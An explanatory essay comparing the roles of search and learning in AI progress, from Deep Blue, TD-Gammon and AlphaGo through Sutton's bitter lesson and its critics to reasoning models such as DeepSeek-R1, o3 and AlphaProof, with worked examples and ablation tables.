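Claude Mythos, which is larger than Anthropic's earlier models, did much better than they did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their results keep improving faster than the old trend.

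A jump and a change of slope can happen together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the change ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. Part of METR's ratio of 1.9 may therefore reflect a one-off gain, though both versions still show considerable acceleration. They rest on very few models, and dprkay admits that the whole pattern could be noise.

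More data settled a similar question about time horizons. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. Data from later models confirmed the faster trend, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts.

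A trend can also be more reliable than any of the points on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grew with task length could make the doubling time wrong, for example if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

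## What search and learning each contribute in game-playing systems

A rating measures a program's strength but doesn't explain it. If AlphaGo's strength came mostly from search, fast hardware explains much of its success, and the same method might fail wherever a program can't predict the effects of its actions. If it came mostly from learning, similar networks might do well at many other tasks. Games are well suited to testing this because developers can run ablations, in which they remove one part of a program and play the rest against the original.

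### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

Deep Blue relied on minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the positions after A as +3 and −1 for White, and those after B as +1 and +0.5. Black would answer A with the reply worth −1, so White should play B, which guarantees at least +0.5. A program that has examined B first can drop A as soon as it finds the −1, without looking at Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

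No program can search to the end of most games, so it needs a way to score the positions where it stops. Deep Blue used a largely hand-tuned function of thousands of factors. This approach worked in chess but not in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go at about 250 and 150. That makes roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Go programmers also lacked a good function for scoring positions, so they couldn't stop the search early as chess programmers did.

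TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, relied much more on learning than on search. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that deep search was impractical because there are 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each. He instead trained a neural network to estimate the likely result of a position. The program scored the position after every legal move and chose the best.

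The network learned by self-play, starting with random moves. Suppose it gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later a 70% chance. The later estimate should be a little more reliable because it is closer to the end of the game. Training therefore adjusts the network to rate the earlier position slightly above 60%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the later estimate.

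After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier backgammon program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. He then gave the network Neurogammon's hand-designed features as well. In 1991 this version lost 13 points over 51 games to leading players. A version with more training and a search two half-moves deep lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and a later one lost 1 point over 40 games. Tesauro's results don't separate the effect of the search from that of the extra training.

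Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, thought TD-Gammon evaluated complicated positions far better than he did. He found its mistakes mainly in technical positions, where a person could calculate the right move. Chess computers had the opposite strengths. Nearly all of TD-Gammon's skill came from learning, but its creator, Gerald Tesauro, expected that searching one half-move deeper would remove many of its remaining errors.

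### One round of AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Rémi Coulom and others introduced in 2006. A program using this method simulates thousands of lines of play and runs more simulations for moves that have done well so far. Earlier Go programs had reached a strong amateur level with it, and DeepMind added the policy and value networks.

Each simulation has four steps, beginning with **selection**. From the current position, the program follows whichever move a has the highest score, and repeats this at each position it reaches:

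Score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigned to the move. N(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c controls how much the program explores. The second part of the score is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P(a) and shrinks as the program tries them more.

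The next step is **expansion**. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program can add a new position there, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the legal moves from that position. AlphaGo added a position only after enough simulations had reached it.

In the evaluation step, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a fast rollout, which played the game out to a win or a loss. The rollouts used a crude move predictor that matched an expert's choice only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the best version of the policy network. But the predictor needed only 2 microseconds per move, while the policy network needed 3 milliseconds.

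In the last step, **backup**, the program includes the result in the average for every move along the path and adds one to each move's count.

Here is a position with three moves after 16 simulations, with c set to 1 for simplicity (AlphaGo used 5):

| Move | P | Times tried | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
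| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

B's bonus, for instance, is 0.30 × √16 / (1 + 5) = 0.20. B has the highest score, so the program follows it. Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at +0.3 but the rollout ends in a loss, which counts as −1. The average of the two is −0.35. After this sixth trial, B's Q falls from 0.20 to (5 × 0.20 − 0.35)/6, or about 0.11. In the next round, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.29, so the program tries A.

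When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often rather than the one with the highest average result, because a few lucky results can inflate the average of a rarely tried move.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo's networks helped its search, but were trained mostly without it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which also used search to help train a single network. This network takes a position and produces move probabilities, p, and an estimate of who is winning, v. AlphaGo Zero doesn't use the rollouts that AlphaGo did.

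During self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Suppose that in the position above they split into 400 for A, 1,120 for B and 80 for C. The network had given the moves 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search has given them 25%, 70% and 5%. The search usually prefers better moves than the network does, since it has looked at what happens next. The training procedure therefore adjusts the network to match the search, and also to predict the winner of the game. It does this by reducing a loss:

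Loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the game's result, +1 or −1, and π(a) is the share of the search's simulations that went to move a. If the network rated the position at 0.1 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term is about 1.09 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.75 if those probabilities matched the search's shares exactly.

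The improved network then guides the next searches, which find still better moves for it to imitate. DeepMind tested each new candidate in 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced that network only if the candidate won more than 55% of them. The loop depends on search choosing better moves than the network would alone. If search returned the network's own probabilities, imitating them would not improve its choice of moves.

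Tesauro suspected that dice helped TD-Gammon learn by forcing it into varied positions, and that chess and Go programs would need another source of variety. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero that variety by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and having the program choose its first 30 moves partly at random.

### Removing one part at a time

For the 2016 paper, DeepMind ran a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo, all on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, at five seconds per move:

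| Search | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 1,517 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

AlphaGo's policy network alone was about as strong as its search with neither network. Adding search and the value network to the policy network gained 1,373 points, and adding both networks to the search gained 1,433. How much each part contributes depends on which other parts are already present, so no fixed percentage of the full system's strength can be attributed to search.

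How much each part contributes also depends on which other parts are present. The value network added 620 points to a program with rollouts but no policy network, and 474 points to one that already had both. Even the program in the bottom row combines search with some learning, because its rollouts and its substitute for the policy network were also trained on human games, though in a much simpler way.

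Brundage wrote that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search, but in the tournament its policy network alone was rated 1,517, far below Crazy Stone (1,929) and Zen (1,888). He may have been thinking of the version without rollouts, which beat the older programs but still used tree search. DeepMind also had a stronger policy network, improved through self-play. It won more than 80% of its games against the original, which implies a lead of about 240 points or a little more, so it was probably still weaker than Crazy Stone.

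A policy network that plays Go better on its own can make the whole program weaker. AlphaGo played worse when the stronger network, trained through self-play, guided its search than when a network trained on human games did. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a varied set of good moves, while self-play had trained the network to concentrate on one. A stronger network can also weaken the program if it is too slow. A larger policy network that averaged its answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board beat the standard one in 69% of games without search. When each guided a search with the same time limit, the larger one won only 5% of games, because each of its evaluations took more than ten times as long.

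By 2017 the network alone had become much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search during play, and the full program was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 GPUs, was rated 3,144. At these ratings, the 2017 network without search would be expected to score about 37% against that earlier version.

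DeepMind also compared four network designs by training them on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo's older layers with residual ones, which let information skip past some of the processing, gained over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about another 600. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of the version that beat Lee Sedol, so network design could account for a large part of the gap. This supports David Silver's remark about the importance of algorithms. But DeepMind took the residual design from image recognition, so part of what looked like one company's leap in Go came from steady progress in another field.

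### Trading training for time to think

Developers can spend extra computation on training or on search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one could replace the other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's version of AlphaGo Zero for several board games. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly.

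Each tenfold increase in training computation raised a program's rating by about 500 points until the program approached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones noted that a simple model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, gives the same win rate. In this model, each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, so a player with two draws beats a player with one exactly two times in three.

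The programs improved smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether they would improve in sudden spikes, as if they had hit on a key insight. The smooth improvement fits the view that capability rises steadily with resources, at least within one method. It doesn't show what happens when someone changes the method, and Jones warned that Hex might be unusual because its rules are so simple. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that developers can use such laws to work out, before training, which size of network will play best for a given budget.

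In Jones's experiments, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search, so a program that needed 150 simulations per move could play as well with ten. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and each move takes one. Ten times the training takes 9,000 more units and saves about 0.93 units per move, so it reduces total compute only after roughly 9,600 moves. More training therefore makes sense for a program that will serve millions of players, while more search is the better choice for a single match.

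Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he joined OpenAI, has given a much larger estimate. After his program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017, he said in talks that letting a program search for about 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is surely an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a poker program on that scale. Search may also have helped so much because earlier poker programs relied mainly on strategies computed in advance, and the first bit of search tends to help the most.

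*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a chess network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a single consumer graphics card. The benefit of extra search tapered off, with the last tenfold increase adding only 137 points. A smaller network trained to copy the first one was rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches. The original was about 240 points stronger with a tenth as many searches, so at this level extra search didn't make up for a weaker network.

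AlphaGo's returns from additional hardware had tapered off. Going from 112 to 176 GPUs, with more CPUs to match, added 61 Elo points, and going from 176 to 280 added 28. Brundage's forecast for the Lee Sedol match had assumed steady returns.

Search can improve play even without a neural network. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a chess program that evaluates moves with a written rule. With 100 simulations per move, it won 82% of games against the same rule without search, and with 1,600 it won all of them.

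The best chess programs still rely on search and learning to different degrees. Stockfish searches enormous numbers of positions with the alpha–beta method and scores them with a small, fast network. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, examines far fewer positions with a much larger network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Yet in one game between them, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break into. Stockfish still rated itself as clearly winning after searching 11 billion positions, but the game ended in a draw.

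### Strong chess without search

Google DeepMind researchers have also tried to remove search from play entirely. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second estimating the value of each legal move in them. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15 billion estimates. During play, the transformer scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people on Lichess.

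Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but the same program was rated only 2,299 against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason. They point out that ratings on such websites are well above ordinary tournament ratings and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. One of Leela's networks also has a reputation for playing at grandmaster level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it won five games out of five without search, but its opponent was rated a little over 2,100, hundreds of points below a typical grandmaster.

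Memorisation can't explain the transformer's results, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But the transformer still depended heavily on search, which Stockfish had done beforehand to produce the training estimates. That search would take about 24 years on a single processor. The transformer also copied the estimates imperfectly. Stockfish, given the same twentieth of a second per move, was rated 2,711, about 400 points higher than the transformer.

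Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned to imitate tree search and tried to improve it further by training it on games against itself in which neither side searched. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The newly solved puzzles were ones where the network had already given the right move a fair chance. It solved none of the puzzles where it had originally given the right move a probability below about 5%. Another version, trained only on puzzles, got much better at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points. In these experiments, at least, self-play without search mostly rearranged knowledge that had come from search.

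### Look-ahead inside the network

Even without a search procedure, a program's network may look ahead in some sense while it processes a position. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different position and measured how its choice of move changed. The effects were unusually large when they changed activity on the squares where later moves of the solution would land. Blocking a single connection that carried information between such squares could also make the network's choice worse. So the network was using information about later moves to choose the first one.

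This does not show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies a great deal with the position.

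Learned habits can also override the look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier analyses on puzzles that the network gets wrong. In many of these, according to Miłosz and colleagues, the network's middle layers find the winning move and the final layer replaces it with a safer one. This caution matters less when the network is paired with a search, as it normally is, because the search may still find the winning move, but nothing corrects the mistake when the network plays alone.

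### How much did search add?

The gap between a network playing alone and the same network with search is the simplest measure of what search adds during play. An Elo gap of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so the ratings also show how much search multiplied a program's chances against its own network:

| System | Network alone | With search | Gain | Implied odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016, five seconds per move | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1,373 | 2,700 to 1 |
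| AlphaGo Zero, 2017, five seconds per move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 210,000 to 1 |
| AlphaZero at chess, 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 54 to 1 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 26 to 1 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, 100,000 searches | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 9,600 to 1 |

The ratings in different rows are on different scales, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. Nobody has played enough games to check odds of 210,000 to 1 directly. Those odds are inferred from games along a chain of opponents of intermediate strength, and games between similar programs may exaggerate the gaps in strength. Even so, search clearly made every network here much stronger, including those that were already very good.

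The gain from search also depends on what counts as playing without it. The chess figures from Ruoss and colleagues in the table are for networks that pick the most probable move. When AlphaZero and Leela instead use their value networks to score the position after each legal move, they are rated 1,992 and 2,418, and the gains from search shrink to 478 and 440 points. Trying each move and judging the result is a search one move deep, although Ruoss and colleagues classify these players as searchless. TD-Gammon used this one-move search from the start.

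Training makes the contributions of search and learning even harder to separate. In every row except AlphaGo's, the network learned by imitating a search, so its rating without search still reflects millions of earlier searches. AlphaGo's value network similarly learned to predict the results of games that the stronger policy network played against itself. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as playing such games out from each position, with 15,000 times less computation. Since networks can learn from search during training and use what they learned to judge positions during play, it is not surprising that the computer scientist Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus have drawn such different general lessons from these programs.

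A cleaner test would be to train the same network by self-play with and without search. DeepMind's closest result is from 2016, when a policy network trained on about 1.3 million games against itself without search. It gained only about 240 rating points over the network that imitated people. AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from search, was about 1,300 points stronger than that self-play network. But it was also larger and better designed, and it trained on 29 million games, so the difference can't be attributed to search alone.

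## Whether learning with search explains progress beyond games

Game-playing programs have improved fairly steadily with more computation, whether developers used it for training or for search. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI as a whole has progressed in the same way. If he is right, landmark results outside games should also arrive when enough computation becomes affordable. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks think Sutton underrates how much human design went into each success.

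### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling price of computation. Sutton says most researchers work as if available computation will never grow. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it helps for a while. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit from any amount of extra computation.

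Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Computer vision researchers similarly replaced hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes with neural networks. Sutton concludes that programs modelled on researchers' ideas about their own thinking are eventually outperformed.

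The argument also suggests why a landmark result might come early. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years, and a result needs 1,000 times as much computation as a typical project can afford today. Typical projects will be able to afford it in about 20 years. A company that spends 100 times as much as a typical project can afford it once the price falls tenfold, in less than seven years.

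Sutton's chess example is less clear than he makes it sound, because Deep Blue used thousands of hand-tuned factors along with its search, and nobody showed that it could have beaten Kasparov without them. The lesson is also vague about timing. By his own account, Go took 20 years longer than chess to follow the pattern. He may be right about which methods win in the end, but forecasting a landmark result also requires knowing how much computation it will take, and the essay offers no way to estimate that.

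### Marcus on what DeepMind built in

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this with a simple formula:

Cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for the algorithms a system starts with, *r* for its built-in ways of representing things, *k* for its built-in knowledge and *e* for its experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. DeepMind's programmers gave it the rules, the structure of the board and Monte Carlo tree search. They also gave it convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every position, so the program didn't have to relearn each pattern for each part of the board. Another built-in procedure used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change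 a Go position's value.

Marcus therefore calls AlphaGo a hybrid of deep learning and older symbolic techniques, which rely on explicit rules and structures written by people. He had recommended such hybrids for years. He compares AlphaGo with DQN, DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had no built-in rules, tree search or knowledge of particular games. He assumes that DQN could not have reached the top level at Go, and infers that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tried DQN on Go and did not report the failure, but he offers no evidence.

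DeepMind's tests support him about tree search, but not about everything else. AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points without tree search. However, the next version, AlphaZero, made no use of the board's symmetries even in Go, and it still won 60 games out of 100 against the AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero had much more computation, which Sutton would expect to make up for missing knowledge.

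Marcus also thought that different kinds of task would need different built-in machinery, such as tree search for board games and operations on grammatical structure for language. In a 2017 debate, he listed ten things that might have to be built into a general AI, including representations of objects and causality. The deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be built in. Marcus called this part of his argument weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, and later results have counted against it. He had expected that a system able to play both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. MuZero played both in 2019, and it learned to predict the effects of its moves instead of using built-in rules to look ahead, though it kept the tree search and the convolution. Language models went further, learning to write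 grammatical sentences without any built-in grammar.

### Brooks on the cost of human ingenuity

Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He argues that systems that learn still need human ingenuity, which shifts to designing the network, choosing the training procedure, and collecting and labelling the examples. One network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red, and Brooks thinks teaching a network the same thing with a huge set of labelled pictures is just another way of building in the knowledge. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, reads Brooks as saying that the famous successes were never examples of pure search and learning.

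Convolution is an awkward case for Sutton. He praises modern vision networks for using little besides convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but a few paragraphs later he lists symmetries among the things people should stop building in. Convolution builds in a symmetry, the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Brooks thought that making networks learn this symmetry would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

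Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested something close to this in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by training transformers with almost no built-in convolution to recognise images. With about 1.3 million training images, the transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks, but with 300 million they did as well or better. Built-in knowledge was therefore an advantage only when data was scarce, as Sutton would have predicted. But people had also invented the transformer, so the experiment doesn't refute Brooks's point about ingenuity.

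Brooks also objected to the resources this approach required. He wrote that computers were no longer improving at the old rate, that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts where a brain uses 20, and that only very large companies could afford to train many networks. One of his readers questioned the energy comparison, because people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill. At 20 watts, that is 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 2,500-watt machine would use in 80 hours. Brooks answered that becoming an expert takes 10,000 hours, but children learn many concepts in seconds that some systems need millions of examples to learn. He was right that individuals and university departments could not keep up with the costs, but large companies have now kept up for seven years the model of progress he called unsustainable.

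Another reader thought that Brooks and Sutton were both right, and that researchers should build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not correct ones. This seems the most sensible position, though it doesn't help much in deciding beforehand which knowledge to include. The disagreement matters for the pace of progress because, if Brooks is right, money for computation can't produce the next landmark result until somebody also finds a suitable design.

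### How reasoning models learn

Language models were a new test of Sutton's lesson, and at first they used a lot of learning and very little search. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI made much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by increasing pretraining by a factor of about a million. These models answered immediately, one token at a time. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write out their reasoning in a long chain of thought before they answer.

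The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its version of the method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started as an ordinary pretrained language model. DeepSeek gave it problems with known answers, had it write several attempts at each, and rewarded those that reached the right answer in the required format. It showed the model no examples of good reasoning.

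Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and four are right. A right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek measured each attempt against its group:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

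During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer. It began to check its work, identify mistakes and try other approaches, although training rewarded only the final answer and the format. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

### Does a chain of thought count as search?

The model does search in a broad sense, because it works through possible steps before giving an answer. It may try one approach, run into a contradiction and return to an earlier point. But no separate program keeps a tree of the alternatives, counts how often the model has tried each one, or sends it back to one it has neglected. The model's own output determines when it abandons an approach, and it may never return to the right one.

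Reasoning models are rather different from the hybrids Marcus had in mind, because nobody built the search into them. He remarked in 2018 that people probably learn to look ahead in games rather than being born with the ability. Reasoning models seem to have learned something similar, though their earlier training had included many texts in which people try things and change their minds.

DeepSeek also tried to add a tree search like AlphaGo's. It divided answers into short steps, used a value model to guide a search through possible steps, and then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. The goal was a loop like AlphaGo Zero's, in which the network learns from its own search and then guides a better one. DeepSeek could not make this work on a large scale, and it suggested two reasons.

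One obstacle to using search with language models was the number of possibilities. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so there are around 62,500 ways to play the next two moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion ways to write the next two tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but then the model tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall.

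The other reason was the difficulty of training a value model. A Go program can learn to judge positions because every game ends with a winner. A half-finished argument is much harder to judge, because it may be correct so far and still not lead to an answer. This was probably the more serious problem. A good language model can rule out most of the ten billion continuations as nonsense, much as AlphaGo's policy network ruled out most legal moves, but a search with a poor value model will keep choosing the wrong branches.

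DeepSeek failed to get a model to improve repeatedly through its own tree search, but thought the method could still improve a model's answers when combined with a value model trained beforehand. This evidence also comes from one company's attempt, which it described in a few paragraphs.

Simpler kinds of search do work with language models. A developer can have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer, or use another model to pick the best one. When OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave these scores on the same mathematics contest:

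| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as judged by a trained scoring model | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from the training and the chain of thought, but choosing among many attempts removed almost three quarters of the remaining errors.

### GPT-4o and o3

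Pretraining loss makes it possible to compare models that learned about equally well from text but differ in their later training. OpenAI says that a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's loss either, as overfeed.news reports. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

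| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Nearly all of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, including the extra reasoning o3 generates before answering. Lorica credits much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to continue the older approach of scaling up pretraining, with about ten times as much as GPT-4. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o but 12 lower than o3.

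Three of Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could think at length before answering.

These comparisons don't separate training from thinking time as clearly as DeepMind's experiments with AlphaGo did. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for o3 as for o1, in both reinforcement learning and reasoning at test time, so we can't tell which produced the extra 6.5 points. OpenAI found that performance kept rising with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, as it had with pretraining. This is good evidence for Sutton's view, though it comes from a company that was selling the models.

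The gains were also unusually cheap. Epoch AI estimates that most developers had been using about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training. For GPT-4.5, it estimates that pretraining cost around $200 million and later training around $2 million. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling the later training was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining. At GPT-4.5's costs, a developer could triple the later training for another $4 million instead of tripling the pretraining for another $400 million.

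The later training can't stay this cheap to scale up. After four triplings, it would cost 81 times as much, or $162 million, and another tripling would be nearly as expensive as tripling the pretraining. Part of the jump from GPT-4o to o3 was therefore probably a one-off gain from spending where developers had spent very little before. Someone who took those 22 points as the normal pace of progress would have expected too much, unless developers kept finding underfunded areas to spend on.

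Pretraining still mattered. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that its pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka says pretraining gives a model knowledge that later training lets it use. DeepSeek's formula supports this. With this formula, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so reinforcement learning needs a starting model good enough to succeed occasionally.

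In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when the researchers allowed many attempts, the original pretrained models solved at least as many. Miłosz and colleagues found much the same in chess, where self-play without search mostly taught a network to prefer good moves it already considered likely. Longer training may do more than this, since it seems very unlikely that a pretrained model would have found the proofs of 2026 just by making enough attempts.

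### Two routes in mathematics

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to AlphaZero outside games. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). It treats proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. A position is the list of statements it still has to prove, and a move is a command, called a tactic, that changes or simplifies one of them. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search uses both to explore possible proofs.

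A Go player needs only one good move, but a tactic in a proof may split a statement into two parts, and the program has to prove both. DeepMind therefore had to change the search so that it scores such a position by its harder part.

Lean rejects any invalid step, so AlphaProof has the reliable signal that DeepSeek's tree search lacked. AlphaProof also needs problems to train on, and too few existed in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof could generate many variations at test time and train on those before trying the original again.

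At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they reached silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

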